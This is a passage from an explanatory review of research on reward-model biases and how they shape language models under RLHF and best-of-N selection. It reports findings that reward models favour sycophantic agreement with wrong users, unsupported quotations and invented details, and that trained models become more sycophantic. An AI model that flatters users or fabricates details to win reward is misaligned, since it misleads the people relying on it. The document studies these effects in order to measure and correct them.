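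The paper's appendix prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy, probably because of a copying error. If GPT-4o had received that instruction, both versions would have kept their lists, and people would hardly have favoured one of them nearly 90% of the time.

Preference classifiers take two responses and say which is better. Three commercial language models in this role (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models showed no such excess, so a developer who replaces a reward model with a language model as judge could introduce a sycophancy problem.

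### Natural pairs and edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. The results are observational, because nobody edited the responses to isolate a cue. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

Jargon was therefore correlated with winning in the natural pairs, even though people rejected it in most of the edited ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that editing made the cue more noticeable. Another likely reason is that technical terms in natural responses often come with expertise, whereas the rewriter added the terms without adding any knowledge. A cue's correlation with people's choices can thus differ from its effect on them, as it can with a reward model's scores.

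The paper also reports the correlation between the difference in a cue across two responses and which response wins. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. Both figures come from the edited pairs, so the correlations among cues in natural text can't explain the gap, though edits that changed something besides the intended cue could. The human average also covers widely varying preferences, since people strongly favoured lists and strongly disliked jargon.

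Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models magnify small imbalances in their training data. This is plausible for lists but fits length less well. They found that length had much the same correlation with human choices in the training pairs as in the edited pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter version, yet the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. Testing the explanation would require retraining the reward models on data without the imbalances.

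They did retrain the reward models, but to correct the preferences. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given cue and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing response. Because the cue then appears only in the losing response, the reward model learns to penalize it rather than ignore it. This helps only if the reward model rewards the cue more than people do. Miscalibration fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It rose by 4 to 5 points for structure and sycophancy, where the reward models' preferences had already matched people's or been slightly weaker. Those increases are within the margin of error, as is the 3-point improvement for length, but an increase is what one would expect from correcting a dependence that wasn't a fault.

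### Agreement that the user deserves

Human votes are a questionable standard for judging sycophancy, because people may enjoy being told they are right. If people voted for the flattering response 80% of the time, a reward model that also preferred it 80% of the time could have zero miscalibration.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined this possibility with a regression on preference labels. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a preference dataset published by the company Anthropic, on 23 features. These included which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Each feature φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of it, −1 if response B does, and 0 if neither does. They then fitted

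P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ αᵢ φᵢ )

with a prior that pulls the weights αᵢ towards zero. The features predicted unseen choices with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effects were small. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Truthful responses were also more likely to win.

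This regression describes annotators, not a reward model, and its "all else equal" means equal on the other features as GPT-4 labelled them. Users are often right, so agreeing with them is correlated with being truthful. If GPT-4 sometimes misjudged which response was more truthful, the regression would attribute some of the effect of truthfulness to agreement, just as noisy quality ratings can make length look important.

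Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked more directly whether the agreement was warranted. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their grader, a language model, labels each claim by its validity and rates how far a response validates it, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of human labellers on about 92% of test items. They applied it to three preference datasets and calculated how much more often the preferred response was the more validating one than the less validating one, in percentage points:

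| Type of claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, annotators favoured validation much more for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Some of the agreement effect in the earlier regression was therefore probably justified. In Chatbot Arena, however, the preference was strongest for invalid moral claims. These differences are observational, so the more validating response may also have been warmer or better written.

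The datasets differ in who judges the responses and what they are asked to do. Chatbot Arena voters are users judging answers to their own questions. The hh-rlhf workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. A reward model that matched Chatbot Arena voters perfectly would often give higher scores to responses that agree with users whose moral claims are wrong, and comparing it with those same voters would not reveal the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when a dataset contains many valid claims, there may be good reasons to prefer responses that validate them, but a reward model trained on that dataset may still learn to reward agreement in general.

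### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Factual questions provide a firmer standard. Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models from their length experiments on questions from four benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often the reward model favoured the response that agreed with the suggestion.

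| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

Ideally, a reward model would side with the user 0% of the time when the user is wrong (first column) and 100% of the time when the user is right (second column). The correct suggestions serve as a control, because a model that marked down all agreement would do very well on wrong suggestions but fail on correct ones. They also show whether a suggestion disrupts the scoring. DeBERTa sided with the user about 60% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so its choices barely depended on correctness once a suggestion was present. AllenAI's model sided with the user about as often when the user was wrong, but almost always when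 the user was right. Its choices therefore still depended on correctness, though the user's opinion often outweighed it.

The experiment also avoids the main weakness of rewriting. Agreement is a relation between a prompt and a response, so Fein and colleagues could create it by editing the prompt and leaving the response unchanged. By comparison, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) scores 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt that contains a misconception. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score for a substantial share of these prompts, but the two sets of responses may also differ in tone or length, so the gap may not be due to agreement alone.

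Some questions pass the "knows the answer" filter only because the reward model got them right by luck. This probably affects DeBERTa most, since its accuracy on the school mathematics problems was no better than chance.

### How much should agreement count?

Fein and colleagues left out the questions that a reward model got wrong on its own, because following the user might be reasonable there. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers and users who suggest one are right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, a suggestion multiplies the odds of that answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is log 4, or about 1.4 points, on the Bradley–Terry scale.

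If the user now suggests B, a reward model that gave A a lead of one point (73% confidence) should switch to B, because 1 − 1.4 is negative. If the lead was three points (95% confidence), it should stay with A. An effect of 1.4 points for agreement is therefore right for these users, but it would be too large for users who are right only 60% of the time, whose suggestions are worth 0.4 points. Even with a perfect measurement of the treatment effect, we couldn't distinguish these cases without knowing how often the users are right.

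The calculation also suggests that some of the deference to users shown in the table was defensible. The filter keeps questions the reward model got right by a narrow margin, and on those questions a usually reliable user's opinion should be able to change its ranking.

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the problem by removing a single direction from the activations, as they had for length. They found the direction by comparing responses that agreed with the user's suggestion to responses that disagreed. The table gives some of the results. Its last column covers questions that the reward model had got wrong on its own, where a correct suggestion could help it.

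| Reward model and benchmark | Sides with a wrong user, before → after | Sides with a correct user, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, BigBench | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, school mathematics | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

In the first three rows, the reward model gave way less often to users who were wrong, but it also lost most of the benefit from users who were right. The direction represents agreement in general, so removing it lowers the score for agreeing with users whether they are right or wrong. In the last row, both figures got worse.

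A more selective correction would need a direction for wrongful agreement alone. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training a linear classifier to separate the activations for agreement with a wrong user from those for agreement with a correct one. The classifier's AUC was 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but between 0.49 and 0.61 for the four other reward models, where 0.5 is chance, so most of these models had little linear signal that a correction could use.

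Some developers use a written document as their standard. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward model as a weighted sum of behaviours listed in a rubric. Its preference labels come from Gemma, a language model that chose between responses using the constitution written for Anthropic's Claude as a guide. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. A second version forces the weights on undesirable behaviours to be zero or negative. The sign then no longer contradicts the constitution, but the weight is still a regression coefficient. If agreeable responses were also better in some way that the rubric leaves out, the positive weight partly reflected that quality, and the constrained reward model will fail to capture it.

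### Hedging

The right response to a cue can also depend on whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues tested this with expressions of uncertainty. They compared a direct answer with the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and U for added uncertainty. Their standard is

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

A hedge should lower the score of a correct answer but raise the score of a wrong one, so no fixed bonus or penalty for hedging is right for both. An average treatment effect of zero would not show that a reward model handles hedging well, because hedges might not affect its scores at all.

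The reward models penalised hedging almost everywhere. On average, they scored a correct answer above a direct wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer was hedged. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly in only 2.4% of cases.

Removing one direction worked much better here than it did for agreement, raising the 2.4% to 47.1%. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for the correct answer without a hedge fell from 99.7% to 65.4% of cases on questions it could answer, and from 98.6% to 33.7% on questions it got wrong. The removed direction seems to have carried a blanket penalty on hedging that hid a more sensible response to the reward model's own uncertainty.

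### The style of particular language models

Fein and colleagues also suspect that reward models favour the writing style of certain language models. To measure style, they calculate how probable a response y to prompt x is under language model m, per byte of text:

s_m = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

They then subtract the median of the same quantity across nine other language models. A positive result means the response is more typical of model m than of the others. They correlate this measure with the scores of 4,800 responses to real users' prompts.

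The correlations were weak, with an average size between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models. The largest single correlation was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and typicality for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranks of the scores, and one of 0.37 for about 14%.

Fein and colleagues describe this as reward models rewarding and punishing particular styles, but no intervention has tested that. The responses also differ in content, and a capable language model may find good answers more probable than bad ones, so the correlations may reflect quality rather than style. The results give some support to this explanation. All five reward models had a positive correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the two built on Llama models had a lower correlation with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than with Qwen. If reward models mainly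 rewarded the style of related models, those two should have had a higher correlation with Llama. The correlations also pool different prompts, a weakness they share with the RewardBench2 correlations for length.

A better test would apply double rewriting to style. One language model would restate another's answer in its own style, then rewrite it back into the original style, without changing the content. If the two rewrites still scored differently, style itself would have an effect. It would be easier to decide whether that effect was spurious than it is for lists or agreement, since it's hard to think of a reason why an answer should score higher for sounding like Qwen.

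### One weight for everyone

Even for length, the standard varies from person to person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied what people reward in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants usually saw four responses to the same prompt and rated each from 1 to 100. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for eleven other text features, the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.14 points lower.

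This result can be true even though people chose the longer version only a third of the time in the edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. The ratings in PRISM are observational, and participants perceived its longer responses as more factual and informative. The responses were also short, with a median of 57 words, so a longer one probably contained more information. The text GPT-4o added to lengthen answers in the edited pairs may have been less informative.

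Participants varied substantially in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's own ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about one person in eleven rates longer answers lower, and about one in six has a weight above 0.4. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings together learns roughly the average weight, so it relies on length too much for some users and too little for others, even if its reliance is exactly right for the group.

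The weight also depends on the request. It was higher for longer prompts and in conversations about controversial topics, so a single number would misrepresent even one person's preferences.

Correcting for this is difficult because individual weights are hard to estimate. Participants had a median of six conversations each. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately, the two estimates correlated at only about 0.02 on average across all twelve features. In their simulations, real differences of the size they found produced correlations nearly that low with so little data. People's stated preferences were more informative about length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

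## Which measure predicts what training will produce

Whether training or selecting with a reward model makes a language model's answers longer, more agreeable or more accurate depends on how each cue correlates with the score across the language model's own responses. This correlation is an observational quantity, and an interventional value can even have the opposite sign. A developer therefore can't predict the direction of the change just from knowing what the reward model relies on and whether that reliance is justified.

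### How training shifts the average answer

Developers usually train a language model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a strength t times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new response probabilities are from the old ones. The best possible solution is

P_new(y | q) ∝ P_start(y | q) · exp( r(q, y) / t )

If one response scores t points more than another, training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by e, or about 2.7, regardless of why it scores higher. So if good answers are long and the reward model gives good answers higher scores, training makes long answers more common.

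The size of the shift is easy to calculate when the reward is linear, r = w·x, and the features of the responses to a prompt are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix S. Multiplying the normal density by exp(w·x / t) and completing the square gives another normal distribution. Its covariance is still S, and its mean is

S w / t

Lamparth and colleagues use this result throughout their analysis. In the earlier example with quality and length, which have weights a and b and a correlation of c, it gives

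change in mean quality = (a + b·c) / t

change in mean length = (b + a·c) / t

The second numerator is the slope from regressing the score on length alone. This slope is the right measure for predicting whether training will make answers longer, even though it was a poor indicator of whether a reward model penalises length.

| Model | Weight on length | Change in length, c = 0.8 | Change in length, c = 0.2 |
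|---|---|---|---|
| A, ignores length | 0 | +1.6/t | +0.4/t |
| B, scores length alone | 2 | +2/t | +2/t |
| C, penalises length | −1 | +1.4/t | −0.4/t |

At c = 0.8, training against model C makes answers longer despite the penalty, because the model rewards quality heavily and better answers tend to be longer. At c = 0.2, the link between quality and length is too weak to outweigh the penalty, so answers get shorter.

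The conditional Shapley value doesn't predict the drift reliably either. Under model C with c = 0.4, the conditional value of length is −0.2 for a response one standard deviation above average on both features, but average length rises by 0.2/t.

The interventional weights are still useful because they carry over to other language models. We can use model C's weights of 3 and −1 to predict the drift for any language model whose value of c is known, which we couldn't do from the 1.4/t rise in length in one language model alone. In practice, though, it may be easier to sample responses from the next language model, score them and measure the slope again.

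### Picking the best of sixteen

Best-of-N selection draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With 16 draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The length of the chosen answer rises in proportion to the correlation between length and score:

change in mean length = 1.77 × (b + a·c) / √(a² + b² + 2abc)

At c = 0.8, the correlation is 0.8 for model A, so the chosen answers are 1.41 standard deviations longer than average even though the model ignores length. For model C, the correlation is 1.4/2.28, or 0.61, and the chosen answers are 1.08 standard deviations longer than average. At c = 0.2, model C's chosen answers are 0.24 standard deviations shorter than average.

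Selection can favour a cue even when the reward model doesn't reward it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports that in best-of-N sampling, reward models gave higher mean scores to responses containing a keyword, although the same models did not favour the keyword in matched pairs.

Training against a reward model can therefore make answers longer even if the model doesn't depend on length, as with model A. When c = 0.8, a developer would have to give model A a weight of −1.6 on length to keep the average length constant. This would cut the gain in quality from 2/t to 0.72/t, because much of what makes answers better in this example also makes them longer. So if answers grow longer during training, that doesn't show that the reward model has a length bias, and removing such a bias may not stop the growth.

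### The same rule without the normal distribution

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves a more general version that needs neither a linear reward nor normal features. Let g be any bounded property of a response, such as whether it agrees with the user. For a given prompt,

E_new[g] − E_start[g] = Cov( g, exp(r/t) ) / E[ exp(r/t) ]

The covariance and the expectation on the right are taken over the starting model's responses. When t is large, so that training moves the model only a little, the right-hand side is approximately Cov(g, r)/t. For a yes/no cue that appears in a share p of the responses, this equals

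p(1 − p) × (observational difference) / t

Suppose 30% of a language model's answers to some prompt contain a list, and those answers score one point higher on average. With t = 5, training raises the share by about 0.3 × 0.7 × 1/5, or 4 percentage points. The increase is the same whether the lists caused the higher scores or merely appeared in better answers. Because the increase is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share, a language model that almost never or almost always shows the cue will barely change at first.

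For best-of-N, the change is N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, the formula gives more weight to the highest scores, so strong selection can have the opposite effect from weak selection.

For example, suppose half of the answers to a prompt correct the user and always score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of those score 0 while the rest score 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, and best-of-2 cuts their share from 50% to 30%. But 16 draws have a 56% chance of including an agreeing answer that scores 3, so best-of-16 raises the share to 56%, and best-of-64 raises it to 96%. The observational difference predicts the effect of weak selection here, but predicting the effect of strong selection requires looking at the top scores.

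The paper also tests the prediction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For roughly 30–40% of these prompts, agreeing responses scored higher on average than correcting ones. The researchers separated these prompts from the rest and applied best-of-N to a language model's ordinary answers in both groups. As N grew, agreement with the user rose in the first group and fell in the second.

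This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of drift, particularly because the researchers measured it on responses from a different language model. However, using the same scores to define the gap and make the selection made a correct prediction more likely. A version of the language model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point across all the prompts. Most of the gaps were negative, so the gaps alone don't explain this increase. A few large positive gaps could outweigh many small negative ones, or the cause may lie elsewhere in the training.

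When the user is wrong, any increase in agreement is unwelcome, so here a developer does want to stop the drift itself. The paper derives the smallest correction that would do so, which is to subtract from every agreeing response

λ = t · log( E[ exp(r/t) | agrees ] / E[ exp(r/t) | corrects ] )

or nothing if λ is negative. For large t, λ is close to the difference between the two average scores. The right amount to subtract is then the observational difference rather than the treatment effect, and it changes with the language model. The paper offers no experiment with this correction. Using it would also require a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a language model in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

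### Length among 64 candidates

The effect of selection depends on the correlation among responses to the same prompt, since best-of-N never compares answers to different prompts. The KL-penalised solution also reweights responses separately for each prompt. For AllenAI's reward model, score correlates positively with length across RewardBench2, which suggests that selection will lengthen answers. Within AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation is slightly negative, which suggests that selection will shorten them a little.

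The three reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023 fit the rule. The higher the within-prompt correlation between length and score, the larger the share of the reward improvement that came from longer answers, but three cases can't establish a pattern.

Fein and colleagues tested whether removing their length probe from a reward model's activations also changes what best-of-N would select. They fitted the probe on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and applied it to 64 candidate answers for each of 512 other prompts. Across the five reward models, the average size of the within-prompt correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. If scores and lengths were roughly normal, best-of-64 would shift the length of the chosen answer by about 0.23 standard deviations before the correction and 0.09 after it. The chosen answers' length-adjusted win rate against reference answers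 also rose for four of the five reward models.

On school mathematics problems, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, a gain small enough to be chance. The two kinds of measure gave different results on these problems. The four newer reward models penalised very verbose solutions, but their scores barely correlated with length among ordinary ones. Best-of-64 should therefore leave length almost unchanged, despite the penalty. The penalty would matter if training led the language model to write very verbose solutions.

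Lamparth and colleagues compared the probe with a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the calibration reduced the average correlation across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four newer reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them further from zero than before. On the mathematics problems, the same four ended up with positive correlations further from zero than before. For one reward model, the chosen solutions became less accurate, by 3.6 points. The method had removed an association that came largely from differences between prompts, which best-of-N selection doesn't use.

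### What happens to the other cues

The drift formula also predicts the side effects of a correction. If a developer removes a weight of d on length, the mean of every other standardised feature changes by

−d × (its correlation with length) / t

Lamparth and colleagues use this to construct four cases with the same reward model and the same correction. Suppose, for example, that the reward model gives one point each for length, confidence and quality, that only quality matters, and that confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The developer corrects the reward model by removing the weight on length. The four starting language models differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality.

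| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/t |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/t | +0.5/t |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/t | −0.1/t |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/t |

The correction improves answers in the first two cases and makes them worse in the last two. No test of the reward model on a fixed set of responses can distinguish these cases, because the reward model, the correction and the test set are identical in all four. Even knowing the true quality of every response in the test set wouldn't help. To tell the cases apart, the developer has to look at what each language model writes.

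Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction shifts another spurious cue without improving quality. They describe it as optimisation pressure moving from one cue to another. This description is slightly misleading in the linear example, because the change in confidence comes entirely from its correlation with length and would be the same if the reward model gave no points for confidence.

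The description fits best-of-N better. Suppose the three features are independent and each has a correlation of 0.58 with the score. Best-of-16 then raises each by 1.02 standard deviations. Removing length from the score increases the other two correlations to 0.71, and those features rise by 1.25 standard deviations instead. Selection therefore raises confidence more than before, even though confidence is independent of length. Quality rises by the same amount, so removing length may well be worthwhile.

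In their training experiment with Skywork-Llama-8B, a length penalty had large side effects, making answers more confident and less accurate. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four training runs at each level.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
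| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so the language model had probably kept the knowledge but become worse at using it in written answers. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words. This agrees with the formula. If hedged answers are longer, length and confidence are negatively correlated, so penalising length raises confidence. The 15-point fall in accuracy is harder to attribute to confidence, which rose by only 0.04. Shorter answers may have left the model less room to work towards the correct answer.

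Agreement with the user could change in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to descriptions of personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the prompt and the language model. The formula therefore predicts that a length penalty would increase unwarranted endorsement on such prompts. The training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but it used a different measure, so a length penalty could still have this effect on personal advice.

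Published corrections rarely include the evidence needed to detect these effects. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works and found none that reported both how a correction changed the quality of a trained or selected model's answers and how it changed other cues it might have affected. They recommend running best-of-N or a short training run with at least two unrelated language models, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

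### When the prediction fails

When a reward isn't linear, the interventional weight depends on the responses used to measure it, so it may not carry over to others. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward with a weight of 1 on length and 1 on its square. The fitted coefficient for length was +1.0 on responses of average length but −1.4 on a set that was 1.5 standard deviations shorter. From the same starting model, subtracting the first coefficient lowered the trained model's true reward by 0.10, while subtracting the second raised it by 0.14. A weight measured on short chat replies may therefore be wrong for a language model that writes essays.

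Training can also take the language model far from where it started. In principle, a developer can predict the result of any amount of training by weighting each of the starting model's responses by exp(r/t) and averaging. But the average soon depends on a handful of responses. Under model C with c = 0.8 and t = 1, the weights are so uneven that 1,000 responses are equivalent to only about five or six equally weighted ones. Lamparth and colleagues warn that such estimates are unreliable when the trained model mostly gives responses that the starting model rarely gives.

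Real training may also break the correlations the prediction depends on. With model B, which scores length alone, the formula predicts that quality will rise by 1.6/t because long answers are usually good. If the language model learns to repeat itself, length will keep rising without improving quality, and the correlation c in its new responses will fall. As c approaches zero, the change in length from a small further training step approaches b/t, so the interventional weight becomes the better predictor. The observational association predicts the first part of training, and developers can update it by scoring fresh samples as training proceeds.

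The formula also describes where training ends, but not how long it takes to get there. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that gradient training stays close to the starting model for a long time if the scores vary little across that model's own responses. Two language models trained for the same number of steps against the same reward model may therefore drift by very different amounts, even if the formula predicts the same endpoint for both.

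## Finding cues that nobody thought to test

An intervention can only test a cue that someone has already named. Length, lists and flattery are easy to name because people notice them in chatbots' answers, but a reward model may also depend on properties that nobody would think to list. Heatmaps are little help in finding these properties. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps gave no clear warning of an artifact the developer didn't know about.

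Several recent methods therefore look for associations in preference data or in a reward model's scores, then edit texts to test what they find. Observational evidence is thus useful even if only interventions can show what a reward model relies on. It is less clear whether a search has to start from associations, or whether it is safe to drop a cue that shows no association.

### Cues written as rules

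In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model writes each candidate cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for whether a sentence contains the word "never". The model sees training examples without their labels, so it can't pick out patterns that go with one answer. A second language model checks each line of code against examples and sends faulty ones back for repair.

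The method then runs every rule on 5,000 labelled examples, split into two parts. It keeps a rule if the rule's association with a label is statistically significant in the first part, after correcting for the number of rules tested, and again in the second. It measures the strength of the association as an odds ratio, the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

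The method then examines a trained classifier for the first time, starting with examples that have the cue but not its usual label. If the classifier treats "never" as a sign of contradiction, it should predict contradiction too often for these examples. For rules that pass this check, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the cue without changing the correct label. Code confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. The classifier counts as using the cue if the edits lower the predicted probability of the label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

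Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The ten strongest cues included shared words, negation and the length of the second sentence. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa used six. Three cues for contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. A fourth, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10 but affected neither classifier. Both classifiers had learned from the same data, so no statistic of that data could have revealed how they differed.

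On two collections of film reviews, the test found no sign that BERT used any of the cues that could be tested (0 of 5 and 0 of 8), although their average odds ratio was about 5. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because words that express sentiment are central to the task and not a shortcut. But BERT may still rely on those words. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so an editor who removed "superb" would probably replace it with a word like "excellent", and a classifier that relies on both words would hardly change its prediction. The test can therefore miss dependence on a group of words with the same meaning, even though it detects dependence on a particular wording.

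Another weakness of the edits is that the editor usually removes cues together when a text contains several. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on what each cue contributes. In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label.

### Findings about a benchmark

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages of the method on RewardBench2, where the label is whether a response is preferred. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. In the subset that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest cues concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. The strongest cues for factual questions were headers. For precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates survived.

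They write that the method "recovers known reward-model biases", but they tested no reward model, so these findings describe the benchmark. Refusing is presumably the right answer to many of the safety prompts, so even an odds ratio of 161 need not indicate a fault in the data. The association still matters to anyone who uses the benchmark, because a reward model that just gave points for apologies could do well on the safety subset. A high score there is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises harmful answers.

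One could test a reward model with this method by replacing the preference labels with the model's own scores and editing responses as before. However, a reward model can depend on a cue that has almost no association with its scores, as the newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' mathematics tests did with length. In the two-feature example, a reward model with a weight of 3 on quality and −2.4 on length shows no correlation between length and score when c = 0.8. The statistical filter, which keeps only cues associated with the score, would discard length in both cases. It is therefore safer to use associations to suggest cues than to require an association before testing a cue further.

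### A search that can leave the sample behind

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, give less weight to the initial association. They define a bias as a cue that a reward model favours and a judge disfavours. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that stands in for people. For a cue A, the two conditions are

R(A) = E[ r(q, y with A) − r(q, y without A) ] > 0

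J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A < 0.5

R(A) is a treatment effect, estimated from counterfactual pairs. The observational difference was considered as an alternative, but responses with an unusual cue may be too rare to sample.

The search still begins by looking for features associated with the reward model's scores. For each of 20 topics, such as dream interpretation or debugging code, six open language models answer a set of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. The researchers then reverse the scores, so the highest-scoring answers appear to be the worst. Another language model receives several answers to the same prompt, ordered by reversed score, and proposes features that distinguish the two ends of the list. The researchers hope that looking for what the apparently worst answers have in common will lead this model to name undesirable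 features.

Up to 64 candidates then go through five rounds of testing. In each round, a language model adds each cue to a sample of answers, and the researchers measure R and J. They keep the cues that best combine a high R with a low J, and ask a language model for four variations on each. They test the final candidates on new prompts and with three different rewriting models, and require both effects to be statistically significant.

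Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. Seventeen candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, reached a last test on unseen prompts, and ten of them passed for both the reward model and the judge. The most surprising candidate was extra space between words. It came from prompts that asked for the assistant's opinion on politics, and it developed as follows:

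| Round | Candidate cue | Effect on the score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first idea, that typos raise the score, came from a single sampled answer that contained one, but adding errors lowered the score. Each round drops only part of the list, though, so a bad candidate can stay on it long enough to lead to variations, and one of these, using triple spaces, raised the score. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so no correlation in the sample could have revealed this cue. The preference for triple spaces was common among topics that call for conversational text, but it did not appear in all of them.

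The second case began with questions about plausible but invented events. The search found that an unsupported quotation from an official or an organisation could raise the score. In one pair, the original answer said that it could not verify whether a video game update had let players on different machines play together. The rewritten answer added that the game's developer had stated "No crossplay changes." Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they wrote their own cue, which added specific false details about the invented event. It raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which on the Bradley–Terry scale corresponds to about a 93% chance of being preferred. The judge chose the version with false details only 16% of the time.

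A search may therefore find a cue that is a special case of a wider dependence, or that merely accompanies it, so someone still has to read the pairs. A dependence can also be limited to some kinds of prompt. On a broad mix of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text among seven formatting cues, but on how-to questions it also strongly favoured lists.

### How far to trust the search

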